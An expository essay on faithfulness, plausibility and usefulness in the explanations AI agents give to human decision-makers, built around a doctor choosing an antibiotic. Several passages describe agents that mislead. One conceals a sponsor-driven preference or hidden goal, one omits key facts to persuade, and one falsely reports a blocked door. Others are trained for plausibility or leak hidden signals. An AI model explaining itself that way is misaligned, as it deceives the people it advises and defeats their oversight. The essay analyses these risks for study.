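# Faithful Explanations from AI Agents and Their Usefulness to the People They Advise

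## The setting: an AI agent advises and a person decides

An explanation from an AI agent is an account, written for a person, of why the agent recommended or did something. Such explanations predate today's language models. In the 1970s researchers built expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to the facts of a case. One of them, MYCIN, recommended drugs for bacterial infections. Clancey's *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* describes additions to MYCIN that explained its choice of drugs, because users could find the advice "puzzling or difficult to accept". The program looked for the fewest drugs that would cover the likely organisms, given the patient's earlier treatments and drug sensitivities. People often struggle to weigh so many constraints at once, so a sound recommendation could look like a mistake to them.

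In current usage, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps. It gathers information, runs other software, makes choices and often acts on somebody's behalf. How much it may do alone varies. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. An advising agent gathers information, analyses it and proposes a decision, but a person decides. Psychologists call such a pair a judge-advisor system, a term that *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) applies to AI. The advisor only supplies advice, while the judge receives it and is responsible for the final decision.

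### The doctor's case

A hospital doctor is treating a 71-year-old man with a fever and a kidney infection. She intends to prescribe ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic. An agent with access to the man's records recommends a different one, ceftriaxone. Before she signs the order, the agent can explain its recommendation, and she can read the explanation or skip it. She then decides whether to keep ciprofloxacin, switch to ceftriaxone or choose a third drug.

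*Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) describes the same sequence in general terms. A case arrives, the person states an intended action, the system proposes the same action or another, the system explains for as long as the person keeps asking, and the person acts. The sequence matters to anyone studying the exchange, because if the doctor had never stated her first choice, a final order for ceftriaxone could mean either that the agent had changed her mind or that she would have ordered it anyway.

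*ADESSE* (2024), a paper on agents that advise people through repeated decisions, gives two reasons a person might refuse a recommendation: the person does not trust the agent, or does not understand why it proposes what it does. A doctor may also refuse because she has information the agent lacks. For example, her patient may have told her that he once reacted badly to a related drug. If the agent's explanation listed the facts behind its recommendation, she could see that this one was missing.

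### Forms of explanation

Suppose the man's record contains an eight-month-old laboratory report that the doctor has not seen. It shows that bacteria cultured from his urine were resistant to ciprofloxacin. The agent could explain its recommendation in several ways.

- Highlighted inputs mark the parts of the record that most influenced the recommendation, such as the line about resistance. One way to compute them is to delete a word and measure how far the model's output moves.
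- Similar past cases show the doctor earlier patients with the same kind of infection and the drug that each received. *Explanation Ontology* (2020), a catalogue of explanation types, calls these case-based explanations.
- "What if" statements, or counterfactual explanations, name a change in the facts that would change the advice: had the old culture shown no resistance, the agent would have recommended ciprofloxacin.
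- A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its answer. It may run to many pages and include abandoned ideas.
- A summary of the trace is shorter and easier to read. The same model or another one writes it, and either may drop a step that mattered.
- Post-hoc text comes after the decision. The agent, or a separate program, writes a justification for a recommendation that already exists.

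Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes systems that choose before explaining from those that explain before choosing. An explanation written after the choice cannot have influenced it, though it may still describe it accurately. When the explanation comes first, the model produces its answer from both the record and the explanation, so the explanation can influence the answer, though it may not. The answer may still depend on an entry in the record that the explanation never mentions.

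### Faithful, plausible and useful

A faithful explanation accurately reports what made the agent choose as it did. A plausible explanation sounds convincing to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. A useful explanation improves the reader's final decisions, which is different from being rated as helpful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility because many papers had conflated them. Researchers have since proposed several formal criteria for faithfulness. Sun treats usefulness, under the name "utility", as another quality that must be measured separately.

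Some definitions still blend these qualities. *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines an explanation as a representation of the reason for an agent's decision, and adds that it should be understandable and acceptable to the person who receives it. The first part requires faithfulness and the second requires something close to plausibility, and an agent's explanation can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

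The doctor's case shows that correct advice with a faithful explanation can still fail to help. Suppose ceftriaxone is the right drug, and the agent chose it by weighing several hundred entries in the record, including the ward that admitted the man and the hour of his blood test. The agent explains its choice faithfully by listing the entries with their weights. The doctor finds the list absurd, learns nothing from it about the infection, and prescribes ciprofloxacin as planned.

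Now suppose that ciprofloxacin was the better drug. The agent writes a fluent paragraph about resistance in older patients, which played no part in its computation. The doctor finds the paragraph persuasive and gives up the right choice. The explanation was plausible but neither faithful nor useful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this combination possibly the worst when the reader believes the explanation is the system's real reasoning. Their example is a judge who consults a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend.

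An explanation can also be useful without being faithful or convincing. Suppose that ceftriaxone is the right drug and that a separate program, with no access to the agent's computation, attaches a garbled note to the recommendation. The note contains a claim about the man's age that the doctor knows to be false, and a link to the old culture, which the agent never used. The note does not convince her, but she opens the link, reads that the bacteria resisted ciprofloxacin and changes the order.

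The explanation helped her because of its verifiability, the extent to which it let her check that the advice was correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single isolated decision, but grants that faithful explanations may help people better understand a system's abilities over time. That possible benefit matters a good deal in a hospital, where the same doctor may consult the same agent every day. If the agent gives weight to the admitting ward, she needs to know that before she meets a patient for whom the ward is misleading.

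Better decisions by the reader therefore cannot prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because the highlights look sensible only when the answer is right. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer.

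### Four cases of agreement and error

Before the doctor reads anything, she and the agent can each be right or wrong about the drug. Chan and colleagues describe the four possible combinations and give the supporting system a different task in each. The table applies their scheme to the doctor.

| Doctor's first choice | Agent's advice | What a good explanation should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Let her confirm the choice quickly, without extra justification |
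| Wrong | Right | Give her grounds to reconsider and switch |
| Right | Wrong | Expose the weakness of the advice, so that she keeps her choice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Make plain how little supports the advice, so that she looks further |

Chan and colleagues think there is only limited guidance to offer when the AI agent and the doctor are both wrong. An explanation that showed the evidence was thin might at least prompt the doctor to consult a colleague or order laboratory tests.

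Over-reliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Schemmer and colleagues illustrate over-reliance with a physician who would have found a cancer alone but misses it after incorrect advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) illustrates under-reliance with a doctor who rejects an AI system's accurate diagnosis. Researchers define these terms somewhat differently, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the competing definitions. Under the older definition, a doctor has over-relied if her initial choice was wrong, the AI gave the same wrong advice and she kept her choice. The newer definition, from Schemmer and colleagues, excludes this case because nobody can tell whether she relied on the agent or on herself.

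The newer definition rests on cases of disagreement, and so does the simplest measure of reliance, the switch rate: how often people drop their first choice for the AI's when the two differ. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) writes a quantity of this kind as Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H], the probability that the final action a matches the AI's recommendation y^AI, given that the human recommendation y^H was different. The formula contains no term for who was right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use two ratios:

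- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first choice and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first choice and wrong advice in which the person keeps the first choice.

A hypothetical example shows why both are necessary. The doctor and the agent disagree in 100 cases, and the agent is right in 70 of them and the doctor in 30.

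| | Switch rate | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Explanation that persuades equally in all cases | 80% | 80% | 20% | 62 |
| Explanation that helps her tell right advice from wrong | 59% | 80% | 90% | 83 |

The merely persuasive explanation improves the doctor's decisions only because the agent is right more often than she is. She would have done better still by following the agent every time, which would have given her 70 right decisions. If she were right in 70 of the disagreements and the agent in 30, the same persuasion would cut her right decisions from 50 to 38.

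A high rate of acceptance is thus a poor goal, and Mirsky and colleagues aim for appropriate reliance instead. The method of Chan and colleagues is hard to reconcile with their own four cases, because it learns which explanations to show by maximising how often the person takes the proposed action. That goal helps a doctor who is wrong but hinders one who is right.

A designer cannot simply program the agent to persuade when it is right and warn when it is wrong, because an agent that could reliably detect its own errors would have given different advice. The same way of explaining has to make the doctor more likely to follow good advice and less likely to follow bad advice. Faithfulness appeals to a decision-maker mainly because a faithful explanation would show whether the advice has a sound basis. This helps only if the doctor can tell a sound basis from a poor one. It also requires good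 reasons to accompany good advice, but Raees and Papangelis note that advice can be correct while its explanation is incorrect, and the reverse. The agent might recommend the right antibiotic because of which ward admitted the patient, and a doctor who read a faithful account of that would have good reason to distrust advice that she ought to take.

### The possible trade-off and the reader's effort

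An accurate explanation of a recommendation may be long, strange or unconvincing, while a readable one may omit the real reasons or replace them. Designers of expert systems met this problem early. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, observed that existing explanations were little more than traces of the program's detailed steps, and suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. Even a complete trace could lack what a doctor most wanted, the medical reasons for the rules the program had applied, because programmers had often not recorded them in the system. The alternative was a reconstructive explanation, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, describes as a "story" built for the end user from the inputs that contributed to a result.

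Modern models make the problem harder, because their computations need not correspond to any concept that a doctor has a word for. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information. This loss can be harmless, for example if the old culture alone decided the recommendation. One true sentence is then enough, and it is also convincing and easy to check. The trade-off matters when a recommendation depends on many entries, as with the several hundred weighted entries. A summary can include only some of them, and the ones that read best may not be the ones that most affected the recommendation.

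Selecting explanations for the reader's approval makes matters worse. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) list soundness, a guarantee that the explanation gives the real reason for the decision, separately from user satisfaction. They warn that misleading explanations can satisfy people by telling them what they want to hear, and they advise against training a system to learn which explanations make its users happy.

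Besides faithfulness and plausibility, an explanation has an interpretation cost, which is the time and mental effort a reader spends to draw a conclusion from it. Sreedharan and colleagues note that gigabits of supporting proof may suit another machine but not a human being, and they require that a comprehensible explanation not demand unreasonable feats of inference. Length is only a rough guide to this effort. A doctor can see a single highlighted kidney test in a second, but she must then work out how it bears on the choice of drug. Two sentences that state the connection take longer to read but less effort to use.

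She also has to decide whether to read the explanation, while other patients wait, before she knows whether it will correct her, mislead her or repeat what she already knew. If she skips it, it cannot help her, however faithful it is. Mathematical models compare the time spent reading with the chance that reading will improve her decision.

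## What faithfulness to the agent's own reasoning would require

The doctor can tell whether an explanation convinces her, but to tell whether it is faithful, she would already have to know how the agent reached its recommendation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should never test faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation seems, or by comparing it with one that a human expert wrote, because both methods measure plausibility. If the agent chose ceftriaxone for a bad reason, a faithful explanation has to give that reason, and an expert would mark it down. When designers describe a system as inherently interpretable, Jacovi and Goldberg treat the description as a claim that still needs testing.

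### What readers infer from an explanation

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) later found the usual notion of faithfulness incomplete, because people take from an explanation both a chain of causes and an impression of the beliefs and intentions of whatever made the decision. Someone who sees a translation program always give "doctor" a masculine form may conclude that the program believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs.

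Jacovi and Goldberg's case study is a text classifier in which a selector picks out some of the words and a predictor gives an answer based only on those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation, since nothing else reached the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine giving such a system a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and complains only that it was disappointingly short. The selector has learned a correlation between "Iran" and negative reviews. Its training also rewarded it for choosing words that people would cite as reasons, and people avoid citing a country's name. It therefore passes on only "disappointed", and the predictor answers "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would flip the answer, but the reader can't tell that from the highlighted word.

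The selector can also pass information to the predictor in a way readers would not expect. It might highlight the beginning of a text for one answer and the end for another, so that the predictor could ignore the words altogether. To test whether existing systems allowed this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess the systems' decisions from the pattern of highlighting alone. For one system on film reviews, it was right 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This shows that the system's design did not prevent the predictor from using the pattern, but not that the predictor did use it.

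An explanation therefore has to be accurate as its audience will understand it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against pursuing plausibility as a way to achieve this, even though it would seem to rule out highlights that carry their message in punctuation marks. An explainer may want to persuade, but the person receiving the explanation wants to understand the decision and judge it for herself. A system built to sound plausible will also sound plausible when it is wrong, which makes its errors look less like innocent mistakes and more like lies. They conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. Their objection leaves room for clear writing, but it does apply to a designer who rewards the agent for paragraphs that doctors accept, because this trains the agent to persuade doctors about antibiotics even when it shouldn't.

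### Four requirements, tested on the doctor's case

Suppose the agent says it recommends ceftriaxone because an old culture showed bacteria resistant to ciprofloxacin. That explanation is faithful only if the culture affected the recommendation. If somebody deletes the laboratory report from the record, runs the agent again and gets ceftriaxone with the same confidence, the culture probably didn't affect the recommendation.

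The explanation must also not omit a major reason. If the culture affected the agent's advice only a little and the admitting ward affected it a lot, an explanation that mentions only the culture could be true and still give the doctor the wrong idea of why the agent gave that advice.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) combines these two requirements in one rule. The experimenter inserts text into the input and records two values. Influence, I, is 1 if the insertion changes the decision and 0 otherwise. Mention, M, is 1 if the explanation cites the inserted text and 0 otherwise. The explanation is faithful if M equals I. The correlation between I and M measures faithfulness across a set of cases. A model cannot raise its score by citing everything, because M would then always be 1 and could not correlate with I.

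The rule can miss reasons when each would be enough on its own. Suppose the record also shows that the man takes a muscle relaxant that nobody should combine with ciprofloxacin. Either fact alone would have led the agent to avoid ciprofloxacin. When both are present, removing either one doesn't change the recommendation, so I = 0 for both and the agent would mention neither under the rule. A better test would also remove reasons in combination, or measure how much the agent's confidence changes.

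A stated reason must also affect the advice in the way the explanation implies. On the interventionist view of causal explanation, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies to language models, an explanation consists of claims about what would happen if someone changed the state it describes. The agent's sentence implies that it would have recommended ciprofloxacin if the culture had shown no resistance. An agent could pass the deletion test and fail this one if it had learned that patients with any old culture on file tend to be sicker, and so recommended an injected drug for all of them. Deleting the report would change its advice, but changing "resistant" to "sensitive" would not. The doctor, believing that resistance was the reason, would then predict the wrong advice for her next patient.

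Finally, the agent should state how detailed its account is, since every explanation leaves something out. Readers may take a highlighted passage as a summary of everything the system based its decision on, or as evidence supporting a decision that the system based on more than that passage. Jacovi and Goldberg designed a procedure that guarantees the second reading is correct. The predictor first decides from the full text. The selector then looks for a passage that leads the same predictor to the same decision, and the system verifies that it does. In the doctor's case, the agent could state that it had weighed the whole record and that the culture report alone would have led to the same recommendation.

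Such a declaration also defines "major" in the requirement about omissions. If the agent commits to listing every entry that changed its confidence by more than five percentage points, someone can test whether it listed them all.

### What an agent's explanation has to add

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer to one input, an agent works towards a goal over many steps. *TriEx* (2026) presents a framework for explaining language models that interact in games. It observes that highlighted inputs can show what influenced a particular output but provide little evidence of what the agent believed about the other players or how its beliefs changed. The framework therefore records the agent's own explanations, its explicit beliefs about the other players, and third-person audits based on the record of play.

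The hospital agent might also propose a whole course of treatment: ceftriaxone tonight, a new urine culture in the morning, tablets once the result arrives, and discharge on Friday. The doctor assumes that the goal is to cure the infection. If the hospital has also set the agent to shorten stays, the agent may have chosen the drug because it allows a Friday discharge, and an explanation that mentions only bacteria would mislead her about the plan's purpose.

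The explanation also has to report the agent's beliefs, including the false ones. If the agent relied on a kidney test from last year, a faithful explanation gives last year's figure. Written plans are weak evidence of such beliefs. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent's stated plans and its reasons for using a tool may not determine what happens, and may instead be plausible after-the-fact justifications. An agent might write that it will consult the hospital's guideline to choose a drug, even though it would order the same drug whatever the guideline recommended. The paper criticizes earlier remedies for not checking whether the evidence available to the agent at the time supported each step. That check would catch the outdated kidney test but not the misleading claim about the guideline, because a step can be well supported and still play no part in the choice.

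A faithful explanation would also have to cover the options that the agent rejected. According to *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), nobody can independently assess a choice made within a long reasoning trace before identifying the alternatives and the criterion for comparing them. The alternatives matter because people who ask about a decision usually want to know why one option was chosen over another. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which explains why Elmo drank but not why he chose water over tea. Similarly, a bacterial infection explains why the agent recommended an antibiotic, but the doctor wants to know why it didn't recommend ciprofloxacin. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats such a question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. The planner can then find the best plan that includes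 ciprofloxacin, and the doctor can compare it with the original plan.

A plan also covers events that may never happen. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) distinguish explaining behaviour that a person has just watched from explaining a policy, which prescribes an action for every situation. An explanation of observed behaviour only has to justify what occurred, while an explanation of a policy may have to cover very unlikely situations. They consider the second kind more relevant when a person and a system are agreeing on what to do, as the doctor and the agent are. If the agent has no plan for a morning culture that shows resistance to ceftriaxone as well, the doctor needs to know before she signs the order.

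### A planning agent with an explicit model

These demands are easiest to meet when the agent's reasons are already listed, as they are in a classical planner's model. The model contains the facts of the situation, the goal, and the available actions, with each action's requirements, effects and numerical weight. The planner searches for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the lowest total weight, so the model and the search together fully explain its decision.

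Most people would not want to read all that, and they already know much of it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the agent should tell the person only the facts on which their models differ. In the paper's example, a robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. To a person who does not know this, tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. Telling the person only that driving requires a tucked arm makes the plan look right.

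In their notation the planner has a model M^R, the person has a model M^H, and π* is the cheapest plan in M^R. An explanation E is a set of corrections to M^H, every one of them true in M^R. It is complete if π* is also the cheapest plan in the corrected model:

C(π*, M^H + E) = C*(M^H + E)

Here C is the cost of a plan in a given model, and C* is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. So "complete" means only that the corrections are enough to make the plan look best to the person. The agent may still have left a great deal out.

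As a small invented example, suppose the doctor wants a scan of the man's kidneys as soon as possible and a planning agent arranges it. The hospital has three scanners. The doctor expects the agent to book the one on the ground floor, but the agent recommends the one in the east building. The doctor's and the agent's models differ on four facts. The ground-floor scanner is closed for repair, the north building has an hour's queue, the lift to the east building is broken, which adds half an hour, and the pharmacy has moved. The table gives the minutes until the scan as the doctor would estimate them.

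| What the agent has told her | Ground floor | North | East | Best choice in her view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 45 | 30 | Ground floor |
| The closure | unavailable | 45 | 30 | East |
| The closure and the lift | unavailable | 45 | 60 | North |
| The closure and the queue | unavailable | 105 | 30 | East |
| All four facts | unavailable | 105 | 60 | East |

Telling her all four facts gives a complete explanation, though the one about the pharmacy is useless. The shortest complete explanation, which Chakraborti and colleagues call minimally complete, is the closure alone. But if a porter then mentions the broken lift, north will look faster to her and the recommendation will look like a mistake. An explanation is monotonic if no further true correction can undo it. The shortest monotonic explanation here is the closure and the queue together, after which she will prefer east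 whether or not she hears about the lift.

The one-sentence explanation is selective but true. The closure made a difference in the agent's own model, because the agent would have chosen the ground floor had that scanner been open. The queue made a difference too, because without it the agent would have sent the man north, which would take 45 minutes against 60. The agent can leave the queue out of the short explanation only because the doctor wrongly believes that she can get him to the east building in 30 minutes. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge in their book that minimal explanations may amount to lies by omission where they rely on a person's false beliefs. The agent could avoid misleading her by adding that the closure is only one of the facts that decided its choice.

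Explanations in the 2017 tests could be both short and robust. In block-stacking problems where the two models differed in ten places, the minimally complete explanations contained two or three corrections and the monotonic ones three to five. With ten differences, though, the search for a minimally complete explanation could be slow, taking between 48 seconds and almost two hours.

In a second paper with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) studied how people explain plans themselves. They gave participants an accurate map of a disaster site, a plan for crossing it, and a teammate's outdated map to correct. Twelve participants chose freely what to include, and most of their explanations marked every difference between the maps. Ten others were told to use as little information as they needed, and they mostly gave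 minimally complete explanations. Both groups were small. Participants were surer that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added their own remarks in free text.

Requiring an explanation to be true also does not determine which facts it should include. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that a problem can have several minimal explanations, and that users value them differently even when the explanations are equivalent in theory.

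Everything so far depends on the rule that corrections must be true in the planner's model. Without that rule, the agent could search for the most convenient falsehood. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) asked participants about a team that falsely reports a door as blocked because this explains its plan in a single message. It also asked about an explanation that achieves its purpose although the team did not use the information in planning. This second explanation could be entirely true and still be unfaithful. Sreedharan and colleagues mention the argument that reconstructed explanations are lies in this sense, because the model the agent communicates never entered into its decision.

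The method also assumes that the agent knows what the person believes and that the person can plan as well as it does. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, a new warehouse employee wonders why a robot keeps detouring to its docking station. Telling her that the station recharges the battery does not help if she believes the battery is full. When the robot does not know what she believes, Sreedharan and colleagues have it learn from similar observers which messages make its behaviour understandable. Every message comes from the robot's own model, so this learning can affect which truths she hears but should not introduce falsehoods.

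### Neural networks and degrees of faithfulness

An agent built on a large language model has no such list of reasons. It computes its recommendation by passing numbers through many layers, and no programmer recorded which numbers stand for resistance to a drug or for the admitting ward. The agent can write out reasons when asked, but Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a language model lacks access to the internal process that produces its outputs. The model generates the explanation the same way it generates the answer, and asking for an explanation may change the answer.

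Sun explains that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers judge faithfulness by proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg identified, but did not endorse, three assumptions behind the tests in use by 2020.

- The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If two agents always recommended the same drugs and a method explained them differently, the method would be unfaithful.
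- The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Two nearly identical patients who get the same advice should then get nearly the same explanation.
- The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Tests that delete one line of the record depend on it.

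Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of the three assumptions holds for language models. The same model can respond differently to the same input. A missing comma can change its answer, so two records that look alike to a doctor may affect the model differently. A model may also use background knowledge to give the same answer after the relevant words are removed. They recognise that this can also be evidence against an explanation, since if the advice stays the same without the facts the explanation cites, the explanation was probably unfaithful. The model assumption is doubtful even for people, since two doctors can write identical prescriptions for different reasons.

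Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". Any explanation loses information, so a critic can always find an input where it diverges from the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness on a scale instead, either by model and task or by group of similar inputs. An agent's explanations might be dependable for urinary infections but poor for pneumonia, and a hospital could use them accordingly.

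*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the grading explicit by defining faithfulness relative to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance for error. For the doctor's agent, the interventions might be deletions of single lines from the record, and the tolerance five percentage points of confidence. The definition also requires that training has prepared the model for such interventions. An agent that has never seen a record with missing lines may react to the gap itself, so its response would reveal little about the deleted line.

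Under the simpler criterion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The observer predicts once with the explanation and once without it, and any improvement counts in the explanation's favour. Later tests of AI systems measure this property, called simulatability. The definition is lenient because an explanation can meet it without describing how the agent reached its answers. An agent trained on the prescriptions of doctors who follow a national guideline might explain that it follows the guideline, and observers would predict it well even if nothing in its computation corresponded to the guideline.

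Accuracy alone does not make an explanation readable either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* discusses systems in which one part describes a model's internal state in words and another part reconstructs the state from those words. The two parts could end up with a private code that preserves the information perfectly but that no human can read.

### Does the doctor need a faithful explanation?

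*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, puts verifiability ahead of faithfulness for a single decision and illustrates the argument with a maze. An AI system reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and draws it. Finding a path is slow, but anyone can follow the drawn one and confirm that the answer is right, no matter how the system found it. The path resembles the certificate for a hard computational problem, which may take exponential time to find but very little time to check.

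Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can help someone check an answer without being faithful, and vice versa. People often solve a problem by quick intuition and then justify the answer by slower reasoning. Someone else can use that justification to check the answer, even though it doesn't describe how they found it. Conversely, the numerical weights of a large linear model may give insight into its decision, but nobody could verify the decision by reading them. Faithfulness can also do harm when a system is right for the wrong reason, as with the admitting ward, because seeing the bad reason can lead a person to reject the correct answer. A person who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from the beginning.

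This argument is strong for one patient on one evening, because the link to the old culture serves the doctor better than any description of the agent's computation. How far the argument extends depends on how much she can check, and Fok and Weld say that in most of the tasks researchers usually study, including medical ones, explanations allow little verification. They describe a harder maze with three exits, where the system names the nearest exit and draws the path to that one only. The path proves that the exit is reachable but not that the others are farther away. Similarly, the culture report gives the doctor good reason to avoid ciprofloxacin but does not establish that ceftriaxone is better than every other drug. For that part she depends on the agent's judgement, so a faithful account of how it made that judgement would be useful.

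Her decisions are also seldom isolated. Suppose she consults the agent for a month and every note it attaches proves correct. She has learned that it was right about those patients, but not that it ignores allergies that nurses record as free text, because no patient with such an allergy has come in. A faithful list of the entries it used would show the omission before anyone was harmed. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, observes that a person with a decision-support tool judges both the world and the tool. Checking a single answer helps her judge the patient in front of her, but she will also rely on her judgement of the tool when she sees the next one.

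Bad motives are harder still to detect by checking one case at a time. Imagine that two antibiotics are equally effective for most patients and that the agent favours the one from a company that paid for the agent's development. For each patient it cites true and relevant facts in favour of that drug. The doctor verifies them all and makes an acceptable decision every time. In any single case, only an account of why the agent preferred that drug would expose the motive, though an auditor might find the pattern by comparing thousands of recommendations. An agent with a hidden goal may also leave it out of its own explanations, which is a reason to want explanations from a method that the agent does not control.

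Fok and Weld accept much of this. They grant that explanations may be more useful for debugging and regulatory audit than for individual decisions, and their argument does not challenge those uses. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which purpose should come first when an explanation cannot serve them all.

In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues add a further standard, actionability, meaning that an explanation can help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They present it as a complement to faithfulness, and describe the explanations that language models give of their own output as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very actionable. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", yet they also recommend that people treat these explanations as arguments to evaluate, whose value does not lie in revealing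 how the model reached its conclusion. These two statements are hard to reconcile. If the doctor can check an argument herself, as she could with the culture report, she can safely act on it wherever it came from, so the warning applies to the parts she has to take on trust.

Their medical proposal keeps those parts small by having the model present the clinical evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Miller had proposed a similar design, called evaluative AI, in which the tool need not recommend anything and instead gives evidence for and against the options the person is considering. Such an agent has no recommendation to justify, but it still selects the evidence, and a biased selection could steer the doctor just as well. Miller recommends this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person has time to explore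 the options.

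## Mathematical models of when an explanation is worth reading

Mathematical models of a doctor's choice to read or skip an explanation show which quantities matter and what follows if readers behave as the modeller assumes, but they can't show how real doctors behave.

### A simple model of switching

The first model is an invented illustration. The doctor is about to reject the agent's recommendation, which is right with probability p. If she reads the explanation, her chance of switching to the agent's drug rises by A when the recommendation is right and by B when it is wrong. A good switch gains G, a bad switch loses L, and reading costs c, all in the same units. On average, reading pays if

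pAG − (1 − p)BL > c

The probability p refers only to cases where the doctor and the agent disagree, and it can be much lower than the agent's overall accuracy. If there are only two drugs to choose from, and the doctor and the agent each choose the right drug for 90% of patients, the agent is right in exactly half of their disagreements.

With G and L both set at 100, the benefit before subtracting the cost of reading is as follows.

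| Explanation | p | A | B | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps her tell right advice from wrong | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| Helps her tell right advice from wrong | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Only persuades | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Only persuades | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 6 − 9 = −3 |

As in the earlier example of 100 disagreements, an explanation that merely persuades helps only if the agent is right in most of those disagreements. If the effort of reading is set at 5, only the explanation in the top row is worth her time.

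When G and L are equal, the benefit splits into two parts:

G × [(2p − 1)(A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2]

The part with A + B comes from persuasion, and it changes sign when p falls below one half. The part with A − B comes from discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and doesn't depend on p. In the top row, persuasion contributes 3 of the 8 units and discrimination contributes 5. At p = 0.4, she loses 3 units from persuasion but still gains 5 from discrimination.

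*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* makes a similar division. It compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but chooses the best occasions to do so, and calls the difference in their results discrimination loss. That loss can be large. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. With that same rate of reliance, they could be right every time if they override the AI only when it is wrong, but will be right just 33.3% of the time if they override it only when it is right.

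Unequal stakes also change the result. Suppose a wrong switch could trigger a severe allergic reaction, so that L is 300. Then even the explanation in the top row has no benefit, because 12 − 12 = 0, and the doctor would do better not to read it.

She can't know A and B for the explanation in front of her, but the hospital could estimate averages. It would record doctors' first choices, show explanations to a random half of the doctors, and count how often each group switches to the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues call A the rise in relative AI reliance and B the fall in relative self-reliance. The model treats both as fixed numbers and doesn't explain why she reacts as she does. It also assumes that she weighs effort against benefit before reading, an assumption researchers have tested with maze puzzles.

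### When checking is worth the effort

The switching formula covers only a doctor who is about to reject the advice. A doctor who is about to accept it may also want to read the explanation, in case it exposes an error. Kuhle (2026) models both situations in *AI-Augmented Research*, but for readers of research papers. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it, or check it. Using a correct result gains V, using an incorrect one does damage D, and checking costs c and always shows whether the result is correct.

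If the chance that the result is correct is ρ, checking is better than ignoring when ρV is at least c, the effort of checking, and better than trusting when (1 − ρ)D is at least c. Checking is therefore worthwhile only at intermediate values of ρ. With V and D both at 100 and c at 20, the reader should ignore results with less than a 20% chance of being correct, trust those with at least an 80% chance, and check the rest. If c is 40, only results between 40% and 60% are worth checking. If c is above 50, she should check nothing and use ρ alone to decide whether to trust or ignore each result.

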